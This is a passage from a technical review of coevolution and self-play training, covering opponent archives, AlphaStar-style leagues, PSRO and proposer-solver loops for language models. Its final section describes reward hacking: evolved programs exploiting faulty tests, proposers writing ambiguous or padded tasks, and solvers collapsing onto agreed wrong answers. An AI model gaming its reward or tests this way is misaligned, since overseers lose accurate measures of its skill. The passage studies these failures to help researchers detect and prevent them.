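A run that settles on D has finished if the goal is a Nash equilibrium, but is stuck at half the available score if the goal is the best average. A run that settles on A has reached the best average but not an equilibrium. The right goal depends on how the program will be used. Average score suits a program that will meet a known mix of ordinary opponents, while an equilibrium suits one whose opponents will look for its weaknesses. KataGo had a superb average score, but the adversary showed how far it was from an equilibrium.

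A Pareto front may remedy over-specialisation because it preserves specialised skills that an average might discard. Noble reports that selecting poker strategies this way outperformed ordinary coevolution. But the front can grow very large, and Cartlidge points out that somebody still has to decide which member to use in each situation. For rock-paper-scissors, *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates* gives all three moves as the solution, which is correct but of little help to someone who has to choose one.

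Ficici showed that the solution concept also affects whether a run's reported best solution keeps improving. An algorithm that finds an equilibrium may later lose it. Benford and Lehre developed a method for proving when a coevolutionary algorithm reliably retains a Nash equilibrium after finding it. The overseer should therefore write down the solution concept before the run starts and save good candidates separately in case the population loses them.

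### Separating a mediocre state from convergence

The most direct way to tell the two apart is to freeze the current champion and train a new challenger against it from scratch, with a budget fixed in advance. If the challenger wins, the champion is not at an equilibrium.

A challenger can beat a champion that is strong overall, as happened with KataGo, so the challenger should also play other opponents and take the fixed reference test. If it does better than the champion there too, the run has probably stopped at a low level. If it beats only the champion, the champion has a specific weakness and should be trained on it, then tested against another new challenger.

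A challenger's failure to beat the champion is harder to interpret than its success, because the challenger may have had nothing to learn from. Pollack and Blair trained networks against fixed opponents from their original run. Against the strongest, the learner improved very slowly at first, when it almost always lost, and faster as its chances of winning approached even. A challenger that starts from nothing should therefore train first against earlier versions of the champion, as the Go adversary did. Several challengers with different starting points or learning methods give a stronger test than one with a larger training budget.

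The number of games also matters. Over 200 games between equal players, chance can easily move the score seven percentage points either side of even, so a challenger that wins 55 per cent of them may be no better than its opponent.

A cross-test against independent runs can miss a mediocre state if those runs have all settled on the same strategy. When Gomes and colleagues ran an ordinary predator-prey experiment 30 times, 23 runs converged on the same predator strategy, driving at full speed until the prey came into view and then chasing it. Two alternatives, in which the predator waited for the prey, were about as effective, but only one run explored them.

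They then tried rewarding unusual behaviour. This produced a wider range of good predators than ordinary coevolution, but the best predator was not significantly more successful, and the best prey did worse. They measured success against opponents from all the methods, not only those from the same run. The ordinary runs had found only a narrow range of strategies, but not markedly worse ones. An overseer would call that a failure if the goal were varied solutions rather than a single good predator.

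Opponents with a different origin are more likely to find a weakness that all the runs share. Funes, Sklar and colleagues (1997) evolved players of the simple computer game Tron against thousands of human users on the internet. Where people are too slow or too weak, a program built on a different method can take their place. The overseer should keep some of these opponents out of training, so that the champion can be tested against opponents it hasn't practised against.

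## Choosing opponents from archives, leagues and diverse populations

Much of the trouble described so far comes from the choice of opponents. A learner that meets only current opponents can forget how to beat old ones, and one that meets only a single style of play isn't rewarded for learning to beat others. Since the 1990s, researchers have been devising rules for which opponents to keep and how often the learner should meet each of them.

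### Saving old champions and rewarding rare wins

In *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, Rosin and Belew (1997) introduced three techniques that later work builds on, and tested them on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe.

The best-known archive is the hall of fame, which keeps the best individual of every generation. Each new individual plays a sample from it as well as the current opponents, so forgetting an old defence lowers its score. This helps when cycles come from forgetting, but it cannot produce a player that beats everyone in rock-paper-scissors, where no such player exists.

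Competitive fitness sharing changes the value of a win. Each opponent carries one point, which everyone who beats it shares equally:

fᵢ = sum of 1/Nⱼ over all opponents j that individual i defeated

Here Nⱼ is the number of individuals that defeated opponent j. Suppose four of five individuals beat the same three weak opponents, and the fifth beats only one strong opponent that nobody else can beat. On a plain count of wins, the four score 3 each and the fifth scores 1. With sharing, the four get 0.75 each and the fifth gets 1, so its unusual skill is likely to survive.

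Shared sampling reduces the number of contests needed by choosing a small but varied set of opponents. It first picks the individual with the most wins in the previous generation, then one that did well against opponents the first did badly against, and so on until the set is large enough.

Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, switched the techniques off one at a time. They evolved networks to play Go on small boards and counted the generations until one beat gnugo, a public program. This took 7 generations on average with all three techniques, 12 without the hall of fame, 20 without shared sampling and 29 without fitness sharing. Gnugo was a weak opponent, since it was apparently not designed for such small boards. Runs this short are also a poor test of the hall of fame, which guards against forgetting over a long run.

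They also evolved networks against gnugo alone. These took 18 generations to beat it and then stopped improving, while the coevolved networks in the same comparison beat it after 5 generations and kept getting better.

In a proposer-solver loop, the closest equivalent to a hall of fame is putting a sample of old tasks back into the solver's training. If the procedure compares several attempts at the same task, an old task affects the model only once the solver starts to fail some of its attempts. The main drawback is the computing time the attempts take.

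### What to keep in an archive

A hall of fame grows every generation, and many of its members are soon too weak or too similar to be useful for training. A Pareto archive keeps only opponents that reveal a difference between candidates. For any fixed set of candidates, this archive can be small. It needs only one opponent for each ordered pair of candidates, against which the first does better than the second, if such an opponent exists. Ten candidates form 90 ordered pairs, so at most 90 opponents are enough to establish which candidates do at least as well as another against every possible opponent and better against at least one.

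Those 90 are hard to find, and new candidates may need new ones. Simione and Nolfi add that Pareto methods suit only contests without chance, and that there are often too many separate objectives for a practical search. De Jong's MaxSolve algorithm is a simpler compromise that limits the size of the archive and discards duplicates and weak members.

Another option is to generate random opponents instead of keeping an archive. The learner can't over-specialise against opponents that are always new, but these opponents never get stronger. Simione and Nolfi cite experiments on the board game Othello in which this method did much worse than a variant of MaxSolve.

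### Training against a mixture

Training against an archive requires a rule for how often to use each opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always trains to beat the latest opponent cycles through the three moves forever. In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past play. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that a proof of convergence followed that year, but that the number of steps can grow exponentially.

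In fictitious play, the average strategy converges, but the latest strategy may keep switching between rock, paper and scissors. The convergence proof therefore doesn't apply if only the final strategy is deployed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) develops fictitious self-play for large games. Because the average matters, the method uses reinforcement learning to find a good response and supervised learning to imitate the average of its own past behaviour.

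Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, generalised the idea as policy-space response oracles, usually shortened to PSRO. An "oracle" here is just a procedure that trains a strong response to given opponents. The method repeats four steps:

1. Play the stored policies against one another and record the average results in a table.
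2. Treat the table as a small game, and calculate how often each side should use each of its policies.
3. For each side, train a new policy against opponents drawn in those proportions.
4. Add the new policies to the store.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both sides start with rock. The best response is paper. If the game is limited to rock and paper, both sides should always play paper, so the next response is scissors. Once all three moves are included, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no further response can do better than break even. The run stops cycling because it kept the earlier moves.

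Other methods differ mainly in how they weight past opponents. Training only against the latest opponent gives the endless chase, weighting all opponents equally gives fictitious play, and using equilibrium weights gives an older method called double oracle.

If the store keeps growing, the equilibrium of the small game approaches that of the full game. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) warns that such guarantees hold only for two-player zero-sum games. They therefore don't apply to a loop like *Absolute Zero*, which is not zero-sum because the proposer earns nothing for a task that the solver always fails.

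Filling in the table also takes a lot of computation. With 50 policies on each side, the table has 2,500 pairings. Adding one policy to each side creates 101 more, and each needs enough games to give a reliable average. In a three-player game, the same step adds 7,651 combinations. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies simulating games as the part of the method that takes the most computation.

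### The AlphaStar league

Ordinary self-play was not enough to produce strong players of StarCraft II, according to *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020). AlphaStar, which reached the game's grandmaster rank in 2019, trained in a league whose members had different jobs. Its developers first trained agents to imitate human games, and then used three types of agent for each of the game's three races:

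- **Main agents** played against themselves and the whole league. These were the agents that the developers wanted to end up with.
- **Main exploiters** played only against main agents, and looked for their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** played against the whole league, and looked for weaknesses that its members shared.

An exploiter does not need to be a good all-round player. It resembles the adversary that beat KataGo, except that the main agent can learn from losing to it. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) reports that the training program periodically reset exploiters to the version trained on human games, so that they would find different weaknesses.

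Main agents met their opponents through prioritised fictitious self-play, which favours opponents that the learner has trouble beating. In the invented example below, an opponent's share of games is proportional to how often the learner loses to it.

| Saved opponent | Learner's win rate | Latest only | Equal shares | Prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 90% | 0% | 25% | 6% |
| Version 2 | 20% | 0% | 25% | 44% |
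| Version 3 | 60% | 0% | 25% | 22% |
| Version 4 | 50% | 100% | 25% | 28% |

The learner can no longer beat version 2. Playing only the latest version would never expose this, and playing every version equally often would spend as much time on version 1, which the learner nearly always beats, as on version 2. But if version 2 is unbeatable, or wins through a fault in the simulator, prioritising it will waste nearly half the learner's games.

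Leagues require a lot of computation because they train several learners to obtain one. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reimplemented the league, and a single training period for its exploiters took more than ten days. Resetting exploiters also depends on a strong starting point. AlphaStar's exploiters could become competitive with the main agent within one period because they started from a policy trained to imitate human play. An exploiter that began with random parameters would spend much of its time learning the basics, but a pretrained language model might provide a start similar to AlphaStar's.

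Adding exploiters does not guarantee robustness. A Go program that researchers trained against successive attackers still lost most of its games to a new attacker.

### Four methods on the same robots

In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca gave four methods the same budget and the same task, which was again predator and prey. The simulated robots were round and 17 centimetres across, and they moved in an arena three metres square. The prey could drive slightly faster than the predator. A contest lasted up to 1,000 steps, and a predator scored more the sooner it touched the prey. The prey's score was one minus the predator's.

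They ran each method ten times, for 75 billion steps per run. That is at least 75 million contests, compared with 200,000 in the 1998 experiments by Nolfi and Floreano. The methods were:

- **Archive**, a hall of fame from which the program drew ten random opponents at a time.
- **Maxsolve\***, a variant of MaxSolve with room for 25,000 opponents. Once the archive was full, it removed members that did no better than some other member against opponents from any phase of the run.
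- **Archive\***, in which ten separately evolving populations on each side filled a shared archive, to make it more varied.
- **Generalist**, which used no archive. It kept 80 individuals on each side and used some of the opponents only to check for improvement.

Nolfi and Pagliuca then chose the best predator and prey from the end of each run, and set all 40 predators against all 40 prey. The averages were:

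| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Generalist champions were significantly better than those of every other method, on both sides. Archive* was significantly better than Archive. Nolfi and Pagliuca rank Archive* above Maxsolve*, but in their direct comparison the difference did not reach their significance threshold.

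Nolfi and Pagliuca divided the runs into ten phases. All four methods made long-term progress when measured against opponents from other phases of the same run, but only Generalist improved in every phase, while the others sometimes got worse. These results are averages over ten runs, so individual Generalist runs may not have improved in every phase.

### How the Generalist algorithm discards local gains

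Every 20 generations, the Generalist algorithm picks ten of the 80 individuals at random, copies them, and chooses the ten opponents that do best against them. The copies evolve against only those ten opponents for 20 generations. The algorithm then tests the evolved copies against all 80, and a copy enters the population only if it scores higher than one of the worst current members, which it replaces.

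Suppose a copy starts with an average score of 0.50 against everyone. After training, it scores 0.60 against its ten training opponents but 0.45 against the other 70. Its average over all 80 is 0.47, so it is worse than the original. An algorithm that measured only the scores against the training opponents would count this as a gain of 0.10. Here the original stays in the population, and the copy gets in only if some current member scores below 0.47.

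When Simione and Nolfi introduced the method, they also tested a control version in which individuals evolved against all 80 opponents, with none held back for checking. The control made no significant historical or global progress in five runs of 150,000 generations. The full method did make progress, and its final predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Training against more opponents therefore did not make up for holding none back. However, the success of the archive methods in 2025 suggests that progress is also possible without holding opponents back.

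The best robots still had odd weaknesses. One otherwise effective Generalist predator spun harmlessly on the spot when a particular prey moved back and forth. The opponents held back for checking also keep evolving, and their results influence which robots survive. They are therefore not a fixed reference test, and an overseer still needs opponents from outside the run.

### Programs that fight their predecessors

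*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested evolution against a growing history of opponents in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a simulated memory of 8,000 cells and try to make one another crash. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model, wrote new warriors and modified existing ones. The experiment did not train the model, so only the warriors evolved.

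The researchers first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written programs, using 1,000 search steps for each. Of the human programs, 96.3 per cent lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9 per cent of them on average.

The collective figure is less impressive than it looks, because it pools the results of 294 warriors. If warriors with a 27.9 per cent success rate succeeded independently of one another, 15 would be enough to cover 99 per cent of opponents. For anyone who has to deploy a single program, the individual figure is the one that matters.

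In the main experiment, each run began with one human-written warrior. The model evolved a warrior to defeat it, then another to do well in a battle with both, and so on, adding each round's champion to the opponents. Kumar and colleagues repeated this from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions on a fixed set of 317 human-written programs. The share of these programs that a champion beat or tied rose over the rounds, and one warrior they chose as an example reached 84.5 per cent.

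They also varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face. Raising this from one to ten reduced three-way cycles by 77 per cent. Both versions used the same game and model, so this is good evidence that much of the cycling came from facing only one past champion.

The 96 runs gradually converged in behaviour, measured by each warrior's results against the human programs. Their code, measured by a numerical summary of the text, stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak and appeared only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs. Their measure of behaviour also counts two warriors as alike if they get the same results by different methods. Still, an overseer who compared only the code would have missed the convergence, and runs that behave alike are less useful for testing one another.

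Variety within the search also helped. The program sorted warriors by how many threads they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best of each type even if it was weak overall. When Kumar and colleagues removed this sorting, the search found worse warriors, especially in later rounds.

The starting point of each search can also affect variety. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, evolved the two sides of a simulated battle in turn, each against 100 varied opponents. When they started each generation from scratch rather than from the previous best solutions, the search kept finding new behaviour at a constant rate, and performance was similar. They repeated each version only three times.

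### What theory proves about diverse opponents

*Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) proves results for an invented game called Reciprocal LeadingOnes. The game has n challenges. In each, the challenger picks one of two positions and the responder replies. The players swap roles only if the reply is wrong, and whoever is the responder at the end wins. A perfect player has to know the correct reply to all 2n positions, but each game tests at most one position per challenge.

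Benford and Lehre proved that an evolutionary algorithm that tests its players only against random opponents needs exponential time to find perfect play, because early mistakes hardly ever change the result. Suppose a player gets the first of 50 challenges wrong and makes no further mistakes. A random opponent replies correctly half the time, so it will almost certainly make a mistake and return the responder's role. The player loses only if the opponent gets all 49 remaining replies right, which happens about once in 560 trillion games. The scores therefore contain almost no information about the first challenge.

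A coevolutionary algorithm with strong and varied opponents needs about n² log³ n games, with high probability. The best previous bound was about n⁵ log² n. The algorithm records how popular each move is at each position and samples new players from those proportions. To preserve variety, it pushes the proportions slightly back towards even. In experiments, this push reduced the average number of games played from 106,000 to 55,000, and it helped in all six types of game tested.

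The proof explains why opponents need to be both strong and varied, but it can't be used to predict how long a real run will take. It covers one algorithm on one game and assumes a population of more than 100 billion times n log n, whereas the experiments used at most 10,000 individuals.

### Keeping an equilibrium once it is found

A population can find an equilibrium and then lose it through mutation. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, calculate how weak mutation has to be to prevent this. They model a predator population and a prey population, and track the share of predator-prey pairs in which both play the equilibrium. An algorithm is stable at a given level if this share almost certainly stays above that level for a time that grows exponentially with the population size.

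One of their results concerns an algorithm that chooses each pair of parents from two candidate pairs, in games with a single strict equilibrium, where either side does worse by departing from it. To hold a share γ, mutation must leave more than this fraction of pairs unchanged:

1 / (3√γ − 2γ)²

The requirement is least strict at a share of 56 per cent, where mutation must leave 79 per cent of pairs unchanged. If each individual is a long string of bits, this allows mutation to alter about one offspring in nine.

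Many evolutionary algorithms flip an average of one bit per string, which leaves only about 14 per cent of pairs unchanged. Benford and Lehre proved that when fewer than 25 per cent of pairs stay unchanged, and the strings and populations are large, every algorithm that chooses each parent from two candidates soon loses nearly all its copies of the equilibrium. An algorithm with this common mutation rate could therefore find the equilibrium and then lose it.

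In tests on three games, the observed limits fell between the theoretical ones. The guarantee does not apply to rock-paper-scissors, which has no strict equilibrium, and it does not ensure that the first copy of an equilibrium will spread. Weak mutation also slows the search. An archive avoids part of this trade-off by storing a good candidate while the population keeps exploring, but somebody still has to recognise the candidate as good.

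### Choosing a remedy and allowing for its cost

The choice depends on what the tests have shown:

| Finding | Remedy to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Old opponents start winning again | A random sample from an archive | New opponents have less influence |
| Rare but useful skills disappear | Competitive fitness sharing | A record of who beat whom |
| Gains do not carry over to other opponents | A Generalist-style check | Extra contests, and fewer opponents to train on |
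| A new challenger finds a specific weakness | Exploiters | Training several learners |
| The game is two-player and zero-sum, and the learner must withstand any opponent | Response oracles | A growing table of results |

A sampled archive is the starting point that needs the least computation. If each individual plays ten opponents from the archive, the number of contests per generation stays the same however large the archive becomes. If each individual instead plays the whole archive, that number rises every generation, and doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the total number of contests.

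An archive slows down change even when it takes little computation to use. When a learner meets all stored opponents equally often, the newest one accounts for 10 per cent of its games if there are ten opponents and 1 per cent if there are a hundred. In a large archive, a new strategy may affect the scores too little for the learner to adapt to it. Kumar and colleagues point out that this partly explains why their warriors changed less in later rounds. An overseer could mistake such a slowdown for convergence, but can check by giving recent opponents a larger share of the games for a while and seeing whether the learner starts to improve again on tests outside the run.

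A run that cycles or stalls doesn't become much more capable. If a better choice of opponents gets it improving again, a testing schedule based on the stalled period may be far too slow. The change can be as simple as a longer list of past opponents, as it was in *Digital Red Queen*. The paper suggests using the same algorithm to find real security exploits or design biological viruses. The overseer should therefore save the current version and run the fixed reference test before changing how a run selects opponents, and test more often afterward until the new rate of improvement is clear.

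## Degenerate tasks in language-model self-play

In a proposer-solver loop, the solver trains on the proposer's tasks instead of against opponents. Training reinforces any behavior that raises the proposer's reward, and writing useful tasks is only one such behavior. A degenerate task earns reward without teaching the intended skill.

People who evolve programs have had this problem for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of it. In 1994 Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their speed over the ground, hoping they would evolve legs or snake-like movement, but he got tall, rigid creatures that picked up speed by falling over. Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop a plane on an aircraft carrier. The software produced a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator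 recorded it as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. A system for repairing a faulty sorting program made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because the test checked only that no items were out of order.

In one account of a 1997 class tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, an evolved player won many games by placing its piece extremely far away. The other programs enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

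In these cases, somebody could look at the result, find the flaw in the test and repair it. But a proposer writes new tests at every step, so one repair is not enough.

### How bad tasks earn reward

Most proposers receive a higher reward for tasks that the solver sometimes fails. The solver may fail because the task is hard or because it is faulty.

Suppose the proposer writes a Python program that prints a set of three words. Python can print them in a different order on each run. If all six orders are equally likely, even a solver that analyzes the program correctly matches the recorded output only one time in six. If the proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, it receives about 0.83 for an ambiguous task.

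A task can also be valid but needlessly convoluted. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer to write theorems in the formal language Lean, where a program checks every proof. When the solver's success rate alone determined the reward, over 80 per cent of the proposer's theorems came to have conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the theorems the researchers wanted to prove. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver can prove such a conclusion by proving just one part of it, so a long one may be hard only because the solver has to find the easy part.

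Trivial tasks can earn reward if the system scores each task relative to others in its batch. Bailey and colleagues' proposer gets nothing for the tasks with the highest success rates in each batch, and the program rescales the remaining rewards so that the best task gets 1. If the whole batch is easy, the least easy task can still get full reward.

Repetition is harder to notice. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) examines questions from R-Zero, a system in which a language model writes and solves its own mathematics problems. The model repeatedly wrote problems asking for the smallest n that makes xⁿ + xⁿ⁻¹ + … + x + 1 divisible by another polynomial. In one version the divisor is x³ + x² + x + 1, and the answer is 3 because the two polynomials are then identical. In another the divisor is x² + x + 1, and the answer is 2 for the same reason.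 R-Zero penalises repeated wording only within a batch, and small changes in wording avoid the penalty.

### A solver that marks its own work

The solver can also fail, particularly when the reward does not use an answer key. Many systems then have the solver attempt each question several times, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward the attempts that match it. This measures self-consistency, which is related to accuracy only as long as the most common answers are usually right.

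In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on three sets of problems without using correct answers. In each case, the model's peak accuracy on separate competition problems was roughly double its starting accuracy. On the largest set, with about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

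*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. When asked for the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula but again answered 0. All its attempts agreed on 0, so they earned full reward.

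Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates how voting changes the model in a simple case with two possible answers and three attempts. If the solver gives the correct answer with probability p, the average update shifts its preference for that answer in proportion to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is 0.048 when p is 0.6 and −0.048 when p is 0.4. Training therefore pushes a solver that is right 60 per cent of the time towards always being right, and one that is right 40 per cent of the time towards always being wrong. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that the tipping point is also one half for larger odd numbers of attempts.

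In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found much the same in practice, using a related reward for confidence. They trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong.

This does not explain why a model would give the same answer to every question. A clue is that He and colleagues saw no collapse under majority voting with 32 or 128 training problems, but consistent collapse with 512 or more, after the same number of steps. Ding's explanation is that the solver uses the same parameters for every problem, and some of them push all answers in one direction, for example towards 0. With N problems, each gets 1/N of the training, so the solver takes N times as long to settle on an answer to it. Every problem trains the shared tendency, so its growth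 rate does not depend on N. With enough problems, it can take over before the separate answers have settled.

Ding tested this on a small network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory was much worse at forecasting individual runs, where it was right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse. The theory is still a reason for caution in self-play, because the loop keeps adding problems.

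Training on wrong majority votes does not always harm a model. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong, and it still improved on other competition problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that voting can often substitute for real checking, but acknowledges that when such training works "remains unsettled".

### Testing rewards and gates separately

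Most attempts to prevent collapse change the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked whether the gate, which filters the tasks entering the training data, matters more than the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, for up to 700 steps. Their training loop was much like that of *Absolute Zero*, but the only tasks were to predict a Python program's output.

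The researchers varied three things:

- **The solver's reward.** In the truth version, an answer earns 1 if it matches the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise. In the agreement version, it earns the share of the solver's 16 attempts that gave the same answer. If ten attempts say 7 and six say 8, each 7 earns 0.625 and each 8 earns 0.375, whichever is correct.
- **The proposer's answer key.** The proposer earns one minus the solver's success rate. To calculate that rate, the program compares the solver's answers either with the interpreter's output or with the output that the proposer itself claimed.
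- **The gate.** The strict gate admits a task only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, every response that the system can read as a task gets in.

All the experiments were repeated on a controlled version of the coding task, which used a tiny invented language with 15 operations. Every valid expression in the language evaluates to exactly one whole number, so outputs are never ambiguous. Because the language is invented, the model cannot have learned its notation in pretraining.

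The table gives each run's final accuracy on test problems of the kind it practised.

| Proposer's answer key | Solver's reward | Gate | Coding | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Interpreter | Truth | Strict | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | Strict | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Strict | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Interpreter | Truth | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
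| Own claim | Truth | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the strict gate, models learned under every combination tested, including one in which neither reward used the truth. The experiments did not pair the strict gate with a truth-rewarded solver and a proposer that supplied its own answer key. Without the gate, performance in all four coding runs fell almost to zero. It also collapsed on two related skills, working out a program's input from its output and writing code.

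The twin task, which uses an invented language, helps separate collapse caused by ambiguous programs from collapse caused by rewarding agreement. Without the gate, solvers rewarded for agreement converged on the same wrong answers and collapsed on both tasks, so ambiguous programs cannot be the whole explanation. Solvers rewarded for correct answers collapsed only on coding, where the proposer had begun to write programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. Solvers can learn little from such tasks, even with a correct checker. The invented language does not allow these programs, so it excluded some of the tasks that the gate would otherwise have to reject.

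The twin provides weaker evidence for learning than for collapse. Each score comes from 150 expressions, so its standard error is about four points. The worst gated run beat the best ungated one by 0.60 to 0.58, a difference of only three expressions, but the falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are far too large to be chance.

Majority voting has collapsed even on problems that would pass any reasonable gate, so Pu and colleagues' conclusion that a strict gate is sufficient for stability is too strong. Shafayat and colleagues used well-formed mathematics problems with known answers, and accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 steps. The most stable settings tested by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 steps. Pu and colleagues' gated runs may have remained stable because voting works better for output prediction, or because the runs stopped at 700 steps. Their experiments show that a gate can prevent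 an early collapse, but not that it makes an agreement reward safe in a long run.

### Why access to the truth sped up the collapse

In the ungated coding runs, the proposer caused collapse in fewer steps when it used the interpreter as its answer key than when it used its own claims, although both runs ended near zero. One might have expected an accurate proposer to protect a solver that is rewarded for agreement.

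In Pu and colleagues' explanation, checking against the interpreter steers the proposer towards clean, well-structured programs, and the solver's attempts agree more easily on clean tasks than on muddled ones. The solver is rewarded only for agreement, which it reaches fastest on clean tasks, and nothing in its reward requires the agreed answer to be correct. The proposer has the correct answer, but it can only choose tasks and cannot signal to the solver that its answer is wrong.

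The proposer's reward, one minus the solver's success rate, does not correct the problem. As the solver's accuracy falls towards zero, this reward approaches 1 for every task. Both roles then score highly, the solver because its attempts agree and the proposer because its tasks look hard.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not test it directly, and the comparison rests on one pair of coding runs. On the twin, the run with the truthful proposer ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18. With the strict gate, the same combination of rewards reached 0.67 on coding. Making one role more accurate therefore does not remove the need to filter the tasks.

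### What happens when a gate leaks

Real gates are imperfect, so Pu and colleagues tested one that admitted every valid task and a fixed share of invalid ones. They trained the solver with the agreement reward, using the proposer's own claims as the answer key.

The share of bad tasks in the training data depends on both the leak rate and the share of proposals that are invalid. With a leak rate of 5 per cent, about 2 per cent of admitted tasks are bad when 30 per cent of proposals are invalid, but 31 per cent are bad when 90 per cent of proposals are invalid. The training data can therefore get much worse as the proposer deteriorates, even if the gate's error rate stays constant.

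The leak first widened the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks, from 0.16 with no leak to 0.44 with a leak of 5 per cent. Over the same range, in-domain accuracy, measured on new problems of the practised kind, fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 at a leak of 20 per cent, but dropped to 0.004 at 40 per cent.

Pu and colleagues also tracked a mixed average, which included easier and less closely related problems. In the run with a 40 per cent leak, this average finished at 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, even though the model had lost the skill it was practising. Anyone watching only the average would have reported a small improvement. The average finished below its starting value only in the run with a 70 per cent leak, at 0.305 against 0.316.

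The reward-accuracy gap is therefore the first measure to watch, alongside an in-domain test. The gap is easy to compute where an interpreter already runs, because the program can record true accuracy without using it as the reward. A widening gap is an early warning but doesn't prove damage, since the gap also widened in runs whose test scores held up. A broad average is still useful for finding side effects, but each test in it should also be plotted separately.

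A further run suggests that even the 5 per cent leak is risky. Pu and colleagues trained with the strict gate for 150 steps and then introduced that leak. In-domain accuracy was 0.420 at step 450 and 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.674 and 0.686 for a run that kept the strict gate. Oddly, the late leak did much more harm than the same leak from the start. They report no repeat runs, so chance may account for some of this difference.

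Self-play also seems to tolerate errors less well than training on a fixed set of tasks. Pu and colleagues cite earlier work in which fixed-task training kept most of its benefit when the checker gave wrong verdicts up to 15 per cent of the time. In a self-play loop, bad tasks also affect what the proposer writes next, so one error can lead to more.

Even the strict gate can pass nondeterministic programs. A program whose output differs in one run out of a hundred gives the same output twice 98 per cent of the time. Running suspicious programs more times would help but would use more computing.

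### Running out of new tasks

The strict gate kept the training data sound, but late in training only about 0.7 per cent of proposed tasks were still entering it. The run with both rewards based on truth learned quickly from new tasks until about step 160, more slowly from stored tasks until about step 440, and then hardly at all.

Loosening the gate did not help. The share of accepted proposals stayed flat up to a leak of 20 per cent and rose only in runs where training had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that difficulty, rather than validity, limited the supply, because the proposer could no longer produce enough tasks of suitable difficulty for the solver. They suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

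A rising acceptance rate can therefore be a bad sign, but it isn't always. In Liu and colleagues' system for household and app tasks, the share of proposals that passed the filter rose from about 45 to 80 per cent as the proposer learned. That filter checks whether a task has a complete description, lists distinct steps and mentions only things the proposer has come across, but it doesn't check difficulty. Jiang and colleagues use two filters, first verifying each problem and then dropping those that the solver gets right in none or all of eight attempts. Logging the share of problems that pass each filter would show whether a shortage of usable tasks comes from faulty tasks or from tasks of the wrong difficulty.

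When Bailey and colleagues kept the proposer fixed, the number of usable problems still fell over time because the solver soon mastered what the proposer could write. But training the proposer for difficulty produced the long "or" statements, so they needed another way to steer it.

### Valid tasks that lead nowhere

The Lean compiler rejects any faulty proof, which makes it a stronger check than running a Python program twice, yet the proposer still degenerated. Such a check keeps wrong answers out of the training data, but it does not measure whether a theorem is worth proving.

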